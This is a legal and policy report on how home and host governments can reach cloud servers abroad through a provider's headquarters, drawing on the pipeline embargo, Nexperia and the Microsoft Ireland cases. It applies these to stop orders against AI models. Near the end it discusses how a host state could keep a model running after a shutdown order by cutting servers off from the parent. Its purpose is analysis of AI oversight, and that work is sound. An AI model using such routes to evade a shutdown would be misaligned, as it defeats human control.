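# Government orders that reach cloud data centers abroad through the provider's headquarters

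## How a government can reach servers abroad through a company's headquarters

Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet from data centers they run in many countries. The largest, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. At least two governments can claim authority over each of their foreign data centers. The host state is the country where the data center stands, and the home state is the country where the provider's parent company has its headquarters. The home state can order the parent to do something, and the parent can then carry out the order on machines in the host state.

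A German limited company (GmbH) might own a server in Frankfurt and employ the people who maintain it. An American parent might own the GmbH, with engineers in the United States running the parent's software that assigns the server to customers. The German authorities can command the GmbH and its staff directly, and German police can seize the server with the right warrant. American police cannot seize it, but an American court or agency can command the parent, which can comply by instructing the GmbH's managers or by sending a command through its own software. If the customer is a hospital in Rotterdam, the Dutch government also has an interest, but much less power over the server.

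Germany's interior ministry commissioned legal scholars at the University of Cologne to examine whether US authorities could obtain cloud data if the American provider set up a subsidiary under German law and kept the hardware in Germany. In the scholars' opinion, US authorities could, as long as the American company can get its subsidiary to hand the data over. Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* describes the freedom of information request that made the opinion public.

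### Making a rule and enforcing it

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people and events. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, divides it into the authority to make rules, to decide disputes and to make people comply. A state can make rules that apply far beyond its borders, but it mostly lacks the power to enforce them there.

Two principles mostly determine whose rules apply. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens in its territory, which gives Germany authority over the Frankfurt server whoever owns it. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals even when they act abroad, and Kamminga includes companies, ships and aircraft among those nationals. That gives the United States authority over what the American parent does in Germany. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes the nationality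 principle as largely uncontested, and European governments rely on it too. France, for instance, requires parent companies to watch for human rights and environmental risks in their supply chains abroad. Neither principle outranks the other, so American and German rules can both validly apply to the same server and require opposite things.

A government that acts on security grounds may also be able to rely on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its essential interests. Ryngaert notes that international law sets few limits on what a state may treat as a threat.

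A state has much less freedom to enforce its laws abroad than to make laws about conduct there. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, still the leading case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Kamminga calls enforcement without the host state's consent absolutely unlawful. Congress can therefore pass a law about what American companies must do with their servers in Frankfurt, but the US government may not send marshals there to shut them down without Germany's consent.

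### What headquarters adds

The home state can get around that limit by coercing the parent company at home, where its executives, bank accounts and offices are within reach. A court can fine the company until it complies, prosecutors can bring charges, and an agency can withhold the licenses the company needs to export chips or software. None of this requires German consent. A private company then carries out the action in Frankfurt, using powers it already has over its own subsidiary and tools.

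A US court can claim jurisdiction over a company that has no American headquarters. The Cologne scholars cite the case of a German software firm that had no US office and took its payments in euros. A US court accepted jurisdiction because the firm had won 156 American customers through its English-language website. But a court can do little to enforce an order if the company has nothing it can seize. The same scholars find it hard to imagine how US authorities would enforce a surveillance order against a company with no connection to the United States. A hyperscaler headquartered there is much more exposed to enforcement.

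The nationality argument also applies to companies based in other countries. The Chinese government can give orders to Alibaba, whose cloud has data centers outside China. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists China with the United States among the countries whose laws compel their companies to provide data wherever they keep it.

International law is unsettled on whether states may do this, at least for orders to produce data. Ryngaert describes such orders as indirect enforcement abroad. More and more Western states issue them or plan to, but the practice is far from universal. In the second half of the twentieth century, US courts were already ordering companies to produce paper documents held in Europe, and European governments were already objecting. According to the Cologne scholars, the US Justice Department holds that control over the data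 matters and the place of storage does not. The obvious objection is that the data leaves Germany just as it would if an American agent had copied it there, so a ban on enforcement abroad protects little if it allows such orders. In practice, the home state's courts usually decide first, and they apply that state's statutes.

### The German subsidiary

One argument against US authority over the server is that the law treats the GmbH as a person separate from its parent, under the doctrine of separate legal personality. The GmbH owns the server, signs contracts in its own name and is liable for its own debts. It is also a German national, so the nationality principle, strictly applied, gives the United States authority over the parent only.

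The simplest way past this is to order the parent to use its rights as owner. The shareholders of a GmbH can dismiss its managers or give them binding instructions, although the managers must refuse any instruction that would break German law. The United States takes a more aggressive approach in its Cuba sanctions, treating the subsidiary as American because Americans control it. Ryngaert notes that other governments have protested but the United States has kept the practice.

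American courts have long taken a broad view of what a head office controls. In a 1959 case about First National City Bank, a federal appeals court held that an officer who can have a branch's records sent to the head office for any business purpose has enough control to have them sent for the government. But a branch is legally part of the bank and a subsidiary is not, so the case does not quite settle whether a US parent controls data held by its subsidiary in Frankfurt. The Cologne scholars still expect US courts to find that a parent controls its subsidiary's data, and to impose fines or criminal measures if the parent refuses to act. They also point out that the courts disagree about the test for control. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to the documents, others whether it can get them in practice. Under the second test, the GmbH's ownership of the server hardly matters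 if an engineer at the parent can copy its contents from Seattle.

A conflict with German law also does not automatically excuse the parent from complying. In 1968 the same bank argued that producing certain records would expose it to liability in Germany. The court weighed the two countries' interests and the hardship to the bank, an exercise lawyers call comity. It ruled for the US government, partly because the bank risked civil claims in Germany but no criminal penalty.

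Still, the legal assessment depends largely on corporate structure, contractual control rights and actual influence over the data, according to the German law firm Heuking (2026). A subsidiary that runs its own software and whose parent has no right to instruct it would be in a stronger position than the one in the example. German data protection authorities took a similar view in 2023. According to JD Supra's summary of their decision, the mere possibility that a foreign parent could order a European provider to disclose data does not count as a transfer of data abroad, but it can make the provider unsuitable under EU data protection law unless the provider adds safeguards. The authorities evidently did not consider a local subsidiary a sufficient safeguard by itself.

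### Disclosure orders and stop orders

The Cologne opinion, like most of the case law, deals mainly with disclosure orders, which require a provider to preserve data or hand it over. A stop order requires a provider to end a service, cut off a customer or halt workloads (the programs that customers run on its machines). An AI shutdown would need a stop order, so the law on disclosure is only a partial guide to it.

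Disclosure orders have their own statutes. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act sets out which providers must hand over which data, and when investigators need a warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers intelligence gathering on foreigners abroad, with much less review, by a court that sits in secret. Even with less review, a provider can win a challenge. According to the Cologne scholars, an unnamed data center for cloud services defeated a 2022 order because the statute did not then cover companies of its kind. Congress widened the statute's definition of a provider in 2024.

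Stop orders usually rest on sanctions or export controls, which legislators wrote mainly with trade and finance in mind. The customer notices a stop order at once, and the German government soon finds out, whereas a disclosure order leaves the Frankfurt server running and the customer may never learn of it. Encryption helps against disclosure orders. The Cologne scholars think a provider without the key would probably have no duty to hand over content, though it might face penalties for having given up its own access. Encryption doesn't help against a stop order, because the provider can switch off a server without the key.

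The host state also has a stronger objection to a shutdown order than to a disclosure order, because an outage in Frankfurt happens entirely on German soil, while a copied file ends up in the United States, where American investigators have at least some claim to read it. The disclosure cases show that US courts will make a head office use its power over operations abroad, but not that a court would uphold an order whose main effect is to shut something down in another country.

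### Regions, control planes and data planes

The effect of a stop order would depend partly on how providers build their clouds. A region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs largely independently of its other groups. AWS builds each region from at least three separate clusters of data centers, far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not take down all of them (AWS, 2024). When the company planned its second region, in Ireland, it considered joining the two into one seamless network but saw a risk that errors would spread between them and cause very large outages, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Keeping regions separate is meant to contain accidents, and it does not prevent the company from deliberately sending the same command to every region.

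The control plane is the software a provider uses to create, change, authorize and delete cloud resources. When a customer requests a new virtual server in Frankfurt, the control plane finds a physical machine with spare capacity, connects the virtual server to the network and to storage, and issues the credentials the server needs.

The data plane is the machines and software that do the customer's computing once everything is set up. AWS designs it to keep working when the control plane fails, and a running server can stay up, and even reboot, without the control plane. So an order that only locked a customer out of the control plane would prevent new servers from starting but leave the existing ones running. To halt those, someone has to send a command to stop or delete them, or cut off their network or power.

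### AI models on rented machines

An AI model in commercial use is a large file of numbers, which its developer loads onto many servers at once. Much of that hardware is rented and can be spread across many countries. If host governments wanted to stop the model, each would have to locate the machines on its territory and find a legal power to act against them, and the model would keep running in any country whose government declined. The state where the companies are headquartered can deal with fewer parties. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026, or order the cloud providers to halt the machines. An order to the cloud providers would matter most if the developer refused or if someone else was running a stolen copy.

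Richardson and colleagues call data center operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason, and estimate that US companies run about half of the data center projects outside the United States, measured by investment. They contrast operators, who can act on hardware that is already installed, with export controls on chips, which take effect before installation. Their proposal is for regulating AI companies over time, though, not for an emergency stop. They warn that a legal claim over a data center doesn't guarantee control of it, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. They expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with the host countries, and in an emergency there might be no time to do so.

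## Host governments that overrode a foreign parent: the 1982 pipeline embargo and Nexperia

A host state that objects to a foreign order can requisition a company's goods or services, compelling the company to supply them whether or not its owners agree. Its courts can also suspend the company's managers and put an administrator in charge. France used a court-appointed administrator against one American parent in 1965 and a requisition against another in 1982. In 2025 the Netherlands used a court and a 1952 emergency law against the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia. The companies involved made trailers, compressors and chips, so these cases are only a partial guide to what would happen with a cloud provider.

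### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to build a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, largely with European equipment. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* called it the largest East-West trade project to date, with a planned capacity of 35 billion cubic meters a year.

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, and the Reagan administration held the Soviet Union partly responsible. From 30 December it banned American companies from selling the Soviets equipment and technical data for refining and transmitting oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the compressors that European companies were to supply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). But the Europeans could still build everything else, and the French company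 Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under a General Electric license.

When officials in Washington considered extending the ban to foreign companies, they knew it would be risky. A secret memo, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, described US legal authority over foreign licensees as "murky". The Treasury worried that courts in allied countries could make the controls "totally unenforceable".

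In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. The Commerce Department made the change on 22 June by amending its export regulations under section 6 of the Export Administration Act, which allows export controls for foreign policy reasons. The European Community (1982) reproduced the definition that brought in the subsidiaries, which covered any organization that Americans owned or controlled, "wherever organized or doing business".

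In its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), the Community called the amendments unlawful under international law and objected to their effect on existing contracts. A second report by the Congressional Research Service (1982) found that most of the European governments and companies involved did not intend to comply, while the Japanese seemed willing to. The German turbine maker AEG-Kanis, for example, stood to lose a $265 million contract, and its parent, AEG-Telefunken, faced possible bankruptcy without it.

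The first open confrontation was over Dresser France, a compressor maker in Le Havre. Dresser Industries of Dallas owned nearly all of it through a company in Liechtenstein. Dresser France had agreed to build 21 compressors for Creusot-Loire, one of the pipeline's main contractors, and after the June amendments Dresser Industries told it to stop.

On 23 August the French government requisitioned the compressors under a 1959 ordinance. Its order covered production as well as shipment, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which backed the American side. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982) reported that representatives of France's two leading opposition groups thought the requisition might be illegal.

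Dresser and its subsidiary sued in Washington the same day to prevent the Commerce Department from punishing Dresser France, as a later order by Judge Joyce Hens Green records. Despite the suit, the department issued a temporary denial order after the first three compressors were loaded onto a Soviet freighter on 26 August. The order barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technical data. Creusot-Loire received one too, for helping with the shipment. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) lists further orders in Italy, West Germany and Britain. The British government had used a blocking statute to forbid several companies to comply with the embargo.

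The department later narrowed the Dresser order to oil and gas equipment. Even so, engineers at Dresser France lost access to their parent's technical database in the United States. The French government could order the factory to ship what it had built but had no power to make Dresser's headquarters in Dallas keep the database open.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France promptly denied being party to any agreement. The extended embargo had lasted less than five months, too short to show how long European manufacturers could have managed without American parts.

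### Sensor: a Dutch court tests the American claim

A court in The Hague ruled on the same American regulations on 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor was a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Houston. It had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Geophones detect ground vibrations and help prospectors find oil. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union, so Sensor cited the embargo and refused to deliver. The buyer sued.

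The court found that Dutch law governed the contract. The American ban could still have excused Sensor if the court had seen reason to give it weight, but the court would not do so if the ban exceeded US jurisdiction under international law. The court considered three possible grounds for jurisdiction.

- **Nationality.** Sensor was Dutch, because its founders had set it up under Dutch law and it had its seat in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries also ties a company's nationality to the law under which it was formed. American ownership did not change this. The court allowed that the answer might differ if Americans had created a foreign company to evade their own law, but it saw no sign of that here.
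- **The protective principle.** The court held that the foreign policy aim behind the embargo was not an interest of the kind this principle covers, such as a state's security or its credit.
- **Effects.** A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that does direct and unlawful harm on its territory. The court could not see how a non-American company would do such harm in the United States by selling the Soviet Union goods that had not come from there.

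It ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a penalty for each day of delay.

The decision came from a district court in urgent proceedings, so its authority is limited. Its reasoning on nationality would still help a German subsidiary that received an American stop order directly, but much less if the order went to the parent. The geophones were not American, but most of a hyperscaler's software is, so the United States could also claim authority over the software as an American export.

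### Fruehauf: an administrator takes over

French judges had dealt with a similar conflict 17 years earlier. Fruehauf-France, majority-owned by Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, had sold trailers and other truck equipment to the French company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. The United States had a near-total embargo on China at the time. Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* describes how US authorities began to investigate. The Treasury told the American parent to stop the deal, and the parent passed the instruction on to its subsidiary.

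Berliet would not release the company from the contract, and the French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. A commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France and perform the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment on 22 May 1965, reasoning that judges should put the company's interests ahead of those of its majority shareholder. Breaking the contract would have wrecked the company's finances and put more than 600 people out of work.

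The Treasury then dropped the matter, because the parent in Detroit no longer controlled the subsidiary and could not be expected to stop it. The administrator thus got the trailers built and gave the parent a defense in the United States. A requisition can give the parent a similar defense, that French law compelled the delivery, but the US government did not accept that from Dresser France in 1982.

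### Nexperia: the minister and the court

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for 33.8 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026). That made China the home state and the Netherlands the host state. But Nexperia also had subsidiaries in China, and the Dutch company was their foreign parent.

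American export controls set off the dispute. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts what a foreign company can receive from American suppliers. The following June, US officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in his post (DutchNews.nl, *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*, 2025). On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company. Zhang had resisted changes that would have shielded Nexperia from the new rule, according to van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025).

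The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order forbade any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for one year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) adds that he could block or reverse company decisions that harmed Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips. He said he had serious indications that production capacity, money and intellectual property were moving improperly from Nexperia to a Chinese company belonging to Zhang. He told parliament that he had kept the order secret, because it was commercially sensitive, until third parties revealed it on 12 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025).

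The act gives ministers unusually broad powers. The original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), lets a minister order anyone who owns, holds or uses goods, including intangible property, to leave them as they are, alter them or maintain them. If the company disobeys, the minister can have the work done at its expense and with its own equipment, and its staff must help. Deliberate disobedience can bring up to two years in prison. The state must compensate those who suffer a loss. A company may also have to carry out an order outside the Netherlands.

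Parliament has since amended the act to refer to preparation for emergencies instead of war or the danger of war. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, asked the minister what emergency he had in mind. Taylor Wessing found no explicit power in the act to block or reverse decisions, and concluded that the minister seemed to have broad discretion.

On 1 October, Nexperia's European managers separately petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. After a hearing on 7 October, it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Its reasons were based on company law. Zhang had placed very large orders for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, with another company in which he had a stake, and Nexperia had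 broken promises to the Dutch state about changing its governance.

The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government had no part in Zhang's suspension. Because the suspension was separate from the minister's order, he could later withdraw the order without giving Zhang his job back.

### China answers, and the company splits

On 4 October 2025 China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia made its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, where workers cut, packaged and tested the chips. The Dutch minister had designed his order so that production at all of Nexperia's factories, and all exports, would continue, according to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. He could not ensure this in Dongguan. The restrictions stalled European car production lines for several weeks, DutchNews.nl (2026)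 reported.

The Chinese units then declared that they would no longer follow instructions from Nijmegen, according to Caixin Global, after headquarters had reportedly stopped paying their staff. Headquarters held back wafers from Dongguan, although the two halves of the company depended on each other. Evertiq (2025) reported that headquarters said it had not stopped wafer shipments altogether.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He cited constructive talks with China and called its steps to restore the chip supply a show of goodwill. By then China had committed to letting exports resume under a trade deal with the United States, which had suspended its ownership rule. Taylor Wessing suspects that pressure from carmakers also played a part. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, Nexperia must still tell the minister when it moves production resources or knowledge between its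 sites.

The court did not follow the minister, and in February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary, which has lost only its voting majority for the duration of the case. The court also acknowledged that after its first measures a rift had opened between the Chinese units and the rest of the company, severely disrupting production.

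### The account lockout of March 2026

At 7:02 p.m. on 3 March 2026, Nexperia's headquarters disabled the office accounts of every employee in China. This part of the dispute most resembles a cloud shutdown, because a parent in one country used its software to cut off a subsidiary in another.

The two sides disagree about the damage. The Chinese unit said staff lost access to Office 365 and to SAP, the software companies use to manage orders and production. In a statement quoted by Reuters reporters Wang, Howe and Sterling, the unit said the lockout disrupted the process for turning orders into production when customers supplied their own wafers, but most operations had resumed by 6 March. MLex's *China warns Netherlands over Nexperia's disruption of China unit operations* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned the Dutch side would bear full responsibility for any new chip crisis.

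Headquarters denied that it had harmed production. In a statement, Nexperia (2026) said that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese unit had fixed any side effects within hours. It said it had acted because managers in China had been separating their computers from the company's network since the last quarter of 2025. They had introduced their own email addresses and collaboration software, removed hard disks from company laptops and moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production to another network.

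Both accounts suggest the Chinese unit got through the lockout without long stoppages. If headquarters is right about the preparations, the unit had several months to prepare. Its factory machines also did not depend constantly on Nijmegen's office software.

### Stalemate in late 2026

The legal fight has since grown, and courts in both countries have issued orders that the other side does not accept. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect daily operations. Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

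On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech and Nexperia China had undermined its rulings. It ordered them to stop interfering with Nexperia's business and to respect the officials it had appointed, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which draws partly on Wingtech's filings, reports that Wingtech must withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan, including one for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge. It says most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

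Wingtech will appeal the ruling, which it says has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Dutch court can still put pressure on Wingtech through whatever the company owns or wants in Europe, but it cannot send anyone into the Dongguan plant.

Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries and the rest of the company may never reunite. Evertiq reports that the court-appointed officials regard the subsidiaries as effectively separate and under Wingtech's control. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers to replace the lost supply. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company,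 though they are looking for investors. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech could endanger the business because of export controls in several major countries.

### Staff, goods and inputs

The Dutch and Chinese governments each had a legal claim to decide how Nexperia should run, and each got its way mainly where the workers and machines were within its reach. The same was true in Le Havre, where France won because the compressors were on French soil and French workers could finish and load them. The parent company in Dallas could give instructions, but it had nobody at the port to carry them out against the French government's wishes.

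Host governments were weakest where the company depended on inputs from abroad. The United States could not stop the shipment of three finished compressors, but it could deny Dresser France the parts and data it needed for its next orders. The Netherlands kept control of Nexperia's headquarters but lost the use of the Chinese plant that finished most of the company's chips. Fruehauf-France was in the easiest position because it needed little from Detroit to build trailers.

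Once delivered, a compressor needs little from its maker apart from spare parts, but a cloud subsidiary needs far more from its parent. Suppose the United States ordered an American provider to shut down its servers in Frankfurt, and Germany responded by requisitioning the data center or having a court appoint an administrator for the GmbH that owns it. Germany would gain the building, the machines and the local staff. Programs already running could continue for a while without the control plane, but the staff might be unable to start new servers, fix software faults or install security updates without the parent's help.

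Timing would be a bigger problem. The compressors were still in Le Havre when France requisitioned them, two months after the American rules changed. A provider can send a stop command to servers in Frankfurt in minutes, before a minister has signed an order. Germany could then requisition the servers, but local staff might not be able to restart them, and customers' data could be unreadable if the parent held the encryption keys.

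The administrator would also give the parent a weaker legal excuse than in Fruehauf, where the Detroit parent could tell the Treasury that it had lost control of its subsidiary. An American cloud provider could hardly claim that while its engineers could still log in to the machines in Frankfurt. To make the claim true, the administrator would have to cut off the parent's access, which might also cut off the updates and control software that keep the service running.

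Nexperia's Chinese units offer some evidence that a subsidiary can prepare for being locked out by its headquarters. They had built a separate network before the lockout and recovered within days. But they could switch to other email and office software, whereas a cloud subsidiary would have to replace the software that runs its entire service. European sovereign clouds are meant to provide this independence in advance.

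A host state could use the same tools to keep an AI model running after the home state had ordered it shut down. If the model's files were already on servers in Frankfurt, German staff could in principle disconnect those servers from the parent. They would have to do so before the stop command arrived, and they would need enough of the provider's software to keep the servers working.

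## The Microsoft Ireland email case, 2013 to 2018

The best-known court case about an American provider's foreign data center began on 4 December 2013, when James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of one customer's MSN email account. Prosecutors had persuaded him that someone was probably using the account for drug trafficking. They served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, but the emails were on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to fetch them. The dispute lasted more than four years and reached the Supreme Court, which ended it without deciding whether Microsoft had to hand over the emails.

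### What Microsoft handed over and what it withheld

Microsoft generally stored email near where the customer claimed to live, partly to make the service faster. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the process in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). Microsoft took the customer's word about the country, and its systems moved the account automatically. After moving an account to Dublin, Microsoft deleted it from its American servers, except for some technical records, some address book data and basic details such as the customer's name and country. Microsoft gave prosecutors the information it still had in the United States and withheld the emails.

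A wholly owned subsidiary ran the Dublin data center, but Microsoft acknowledged that staff at some of its US offices could use a database program to collect data from any of its servers in the world. The warrant covered information in Microsoft's "possession, custody, or control", the American legal test under which a company must produce whatever it can obtain, wherever it keeps it. According to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Vacate the Judgment of the Court of Appeals*, Microsoft never disputed that the emails met the test. The two sides disagreed only about whether Congress had authorized judges to make Microsoft hand them over.

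Microsoft asked Francis to quash (cancel) the part of the warrant that covered the emails. He refused in 2014, and Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision. American appeals courts generally won't hear a challenge to such an order until a judge has found the recipient in contempt for disobeying it, so Microsoft and the government jointly asked Preska for a contempt finding. She found Microsoft in contempt but imposed no penalty. The government could ask for one later only if circumstances in the investigation materially changed, or if Microsoft lost its appeal and still refused to comply.

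### A warrant that works like a subpoena

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, several years before the World Wide Web existed. The act generally forbids providers to reveal what their customers have stored, then makes exceptions, including several for investigators. Before 2018 an investigator's options depended on how private the material was:

- **Basic subscriber details.** A subpoena was enough. Investigators could issue one without showing probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that they would find evidence of a crime.
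- **Other records that did not reveal what a message said.** Investigators needed a court order based on specific facts.
- **The contents of emails.** For recent emails, stored for 180 days or less, investigators needed a warrant from a judge who had found probable cause. For older ones they could use a subpoena or court order instead, if they notified the customer.

The case depended on the meaning of the word "warrant". An ordinary search warrant lets officers enter a place and take things from it, and federal rules confine such searches almost entirely to American territory. A subpoena orders a person or company to hand things over, and American courts had long enforced subpoenas for documents kept abroad.

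The government argued that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act works like a subpoena. A judge must find probable cause, as for a search, but the provider then finds and delivers the data without any officer entering the data center. Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails and would disclose them there, so the government argued that it was not applying American law in Ireland.

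Francis agreed. He pointed out that the warrant sent no American agents abroad and required Microsoft to act only within the United States. He also worried that if Microsoft won, a criminal could put emails out of reach by lying about where he lived.

### The older cases and their daily fines

The government relied on decisions that had forced companies to produce business records from abroad. Judges had backed those orders with daily fines. In the First National City Bank case of 1968, the trial judge fined the bank $2,000 a day and sentenced one of its officers to 60 days in jail.

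The fines were much larger by the time of the Marc Rich case. In 1982 a federal grand jury was investigating Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader whose New York subsidiary had allegedly shifted at least $20 million of taxable income to it. The Swiss parent had no American office, so the government served a subpoena for its records on the subsidiary. The parent objected that Swiss law prohibited it from producing them. The trial judge fined it $50,000 a day until it complied, and the Second Circuit upheld the order. Judge Van Graafeiland (1983) wrote, "The test for the production of documents is control, not location" (*In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich*). The trial judge later refused the company's request to end the fines, as Judge Oakes recorded in a further appeal.

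The court based its authority over the Swiss parent on the alleged harm to US tax revenue, the subsidiary's business in New York and the two directors who lived in the United States.

In March 1983, the US government served a subpoena on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had its headquarters in Toronto, for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank said that Bahamian and Cayman secrecy laws barred it from producing the records, and a Cayman court ordered it not to produce them. The American trial judge still fined the bank $25,000 a day. Judge Fay (1984), in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia*, wrote that the bank did nothing substantial until the fines began to accumulate.

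The bank's later searches support him. On 14 November 1983, just before the fines took effect, it delivered a few documents and insisted that its Bahamian branches had no more. Ten days later an inspector for the bank arrived in Nassau and immediately found others. The bank ended up owing $1,825,000 for 73 days of fines. The Bahamian attorney general and the governor of the Cayman Islands both relented and authorized disclosure in the week when the fines began, so the bank did not have to choose between breaking their laws and paying indefinitely.

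In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed sharply with this approach to subpoenas for foreign bank records, according to Abbell (1987), *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit*. Prosecutors kept using the subpoenas, and *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* notes that lawyers now call them "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas". A 2019 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia records that the government asked for fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks.

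The court held Microsoft in contempt but never penalized it, so the case is poor evidence of how long a hyperscaler would hold out against a court determined to make it obey.

### The Second Circuit sides with Microsoft

On 14 July 2016 a panel of three judges ruled that the warrant could not reach the emails in Dublin. Judge Susan Carney, who wrote the main opinion, started from the presumption against extraterritoriality. Under this rule, courts assume that Congress meant a law to apply only within the United States unless it clearly indicated otherwise. The rule is partly meant to prevent unintended clashes with foreign law.

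The Supreme Court had turned the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States into a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. If not, the court decides whether the disputed use of the provision is foreign or domestic.

The government had conceded that the act's warrant provisions did not apply abroad. Carney found more support for this in the word "warrant", which had traditionally meant an order limited to American territory. The act also let state courts issue these warrants, and she thought it unlikely that Congress would have given those courts powers over data abroad without mentioning conflicts with foreign law.

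That left the harder question of whether the use of this warrant was foreign or domestic. Under the Supreme Court's test, the answer depends on a provision's "focus", meaning Congress's main concern in writing it. The government said the focus was disclosure, which would happen in the United States. Carney decided it was the privacy of stored messages, because the act's main duties protect those messages and it allows disclosure only as an exception. Congress had also said it wanted to extend the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches to electronic records.

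In her view, the invasion of privacy would take place where Microsoft, acting as the government's agent, accessed and seized the emails. The emails were in Dublin, so the seizure would happen in Ireland, regardless of where the customer lived or where Microsoft had its headquarters. Enforcing the warrant would therefore mean applying the act abroad, which Congress had not authorized.

Carney distinguished the older subpoena cases by whose records they concerned. Marc Rich had to produce its own business records, and the Supreme Court treats a bank's account records as the bank's own. Microsoft was only looking after emails in which its customer had a privacy interest. The Second Circuit had never upheld a subpoena that forced a caretaker to bring such material from abroad.

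The weakest part of the opinion is its step from the 1986 act's focus on privacy to the conclusion that the invasion of privacy would occur in Dublin. Carney reasoned correctly that even messages in the cloud have a discernible physical location. But an engineer in Redmond who opens a file stored in Dublin acts in both places, and nothing in the act explains why the server's location should count for more than the engineer's.

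### Judge Lynch's doubts

Gerard Lynch, another judge on the panel, agreed with the result but thought the case was very close. He knew the subpoena cases well because he had been one of the government's lawyers in Marc Rich.

Lynch did not think privacy was really at stake. Prosecutors had met the standard for searching someone's home, and Microsoft did not deny that they could have had the emails if it had stored them in Redmond. The customer's protection depended on a business decision that Microsoft could reverse at any time. But while the emails stayed abroad, no American warrant could reach them, even if they contained a terrorist plot.

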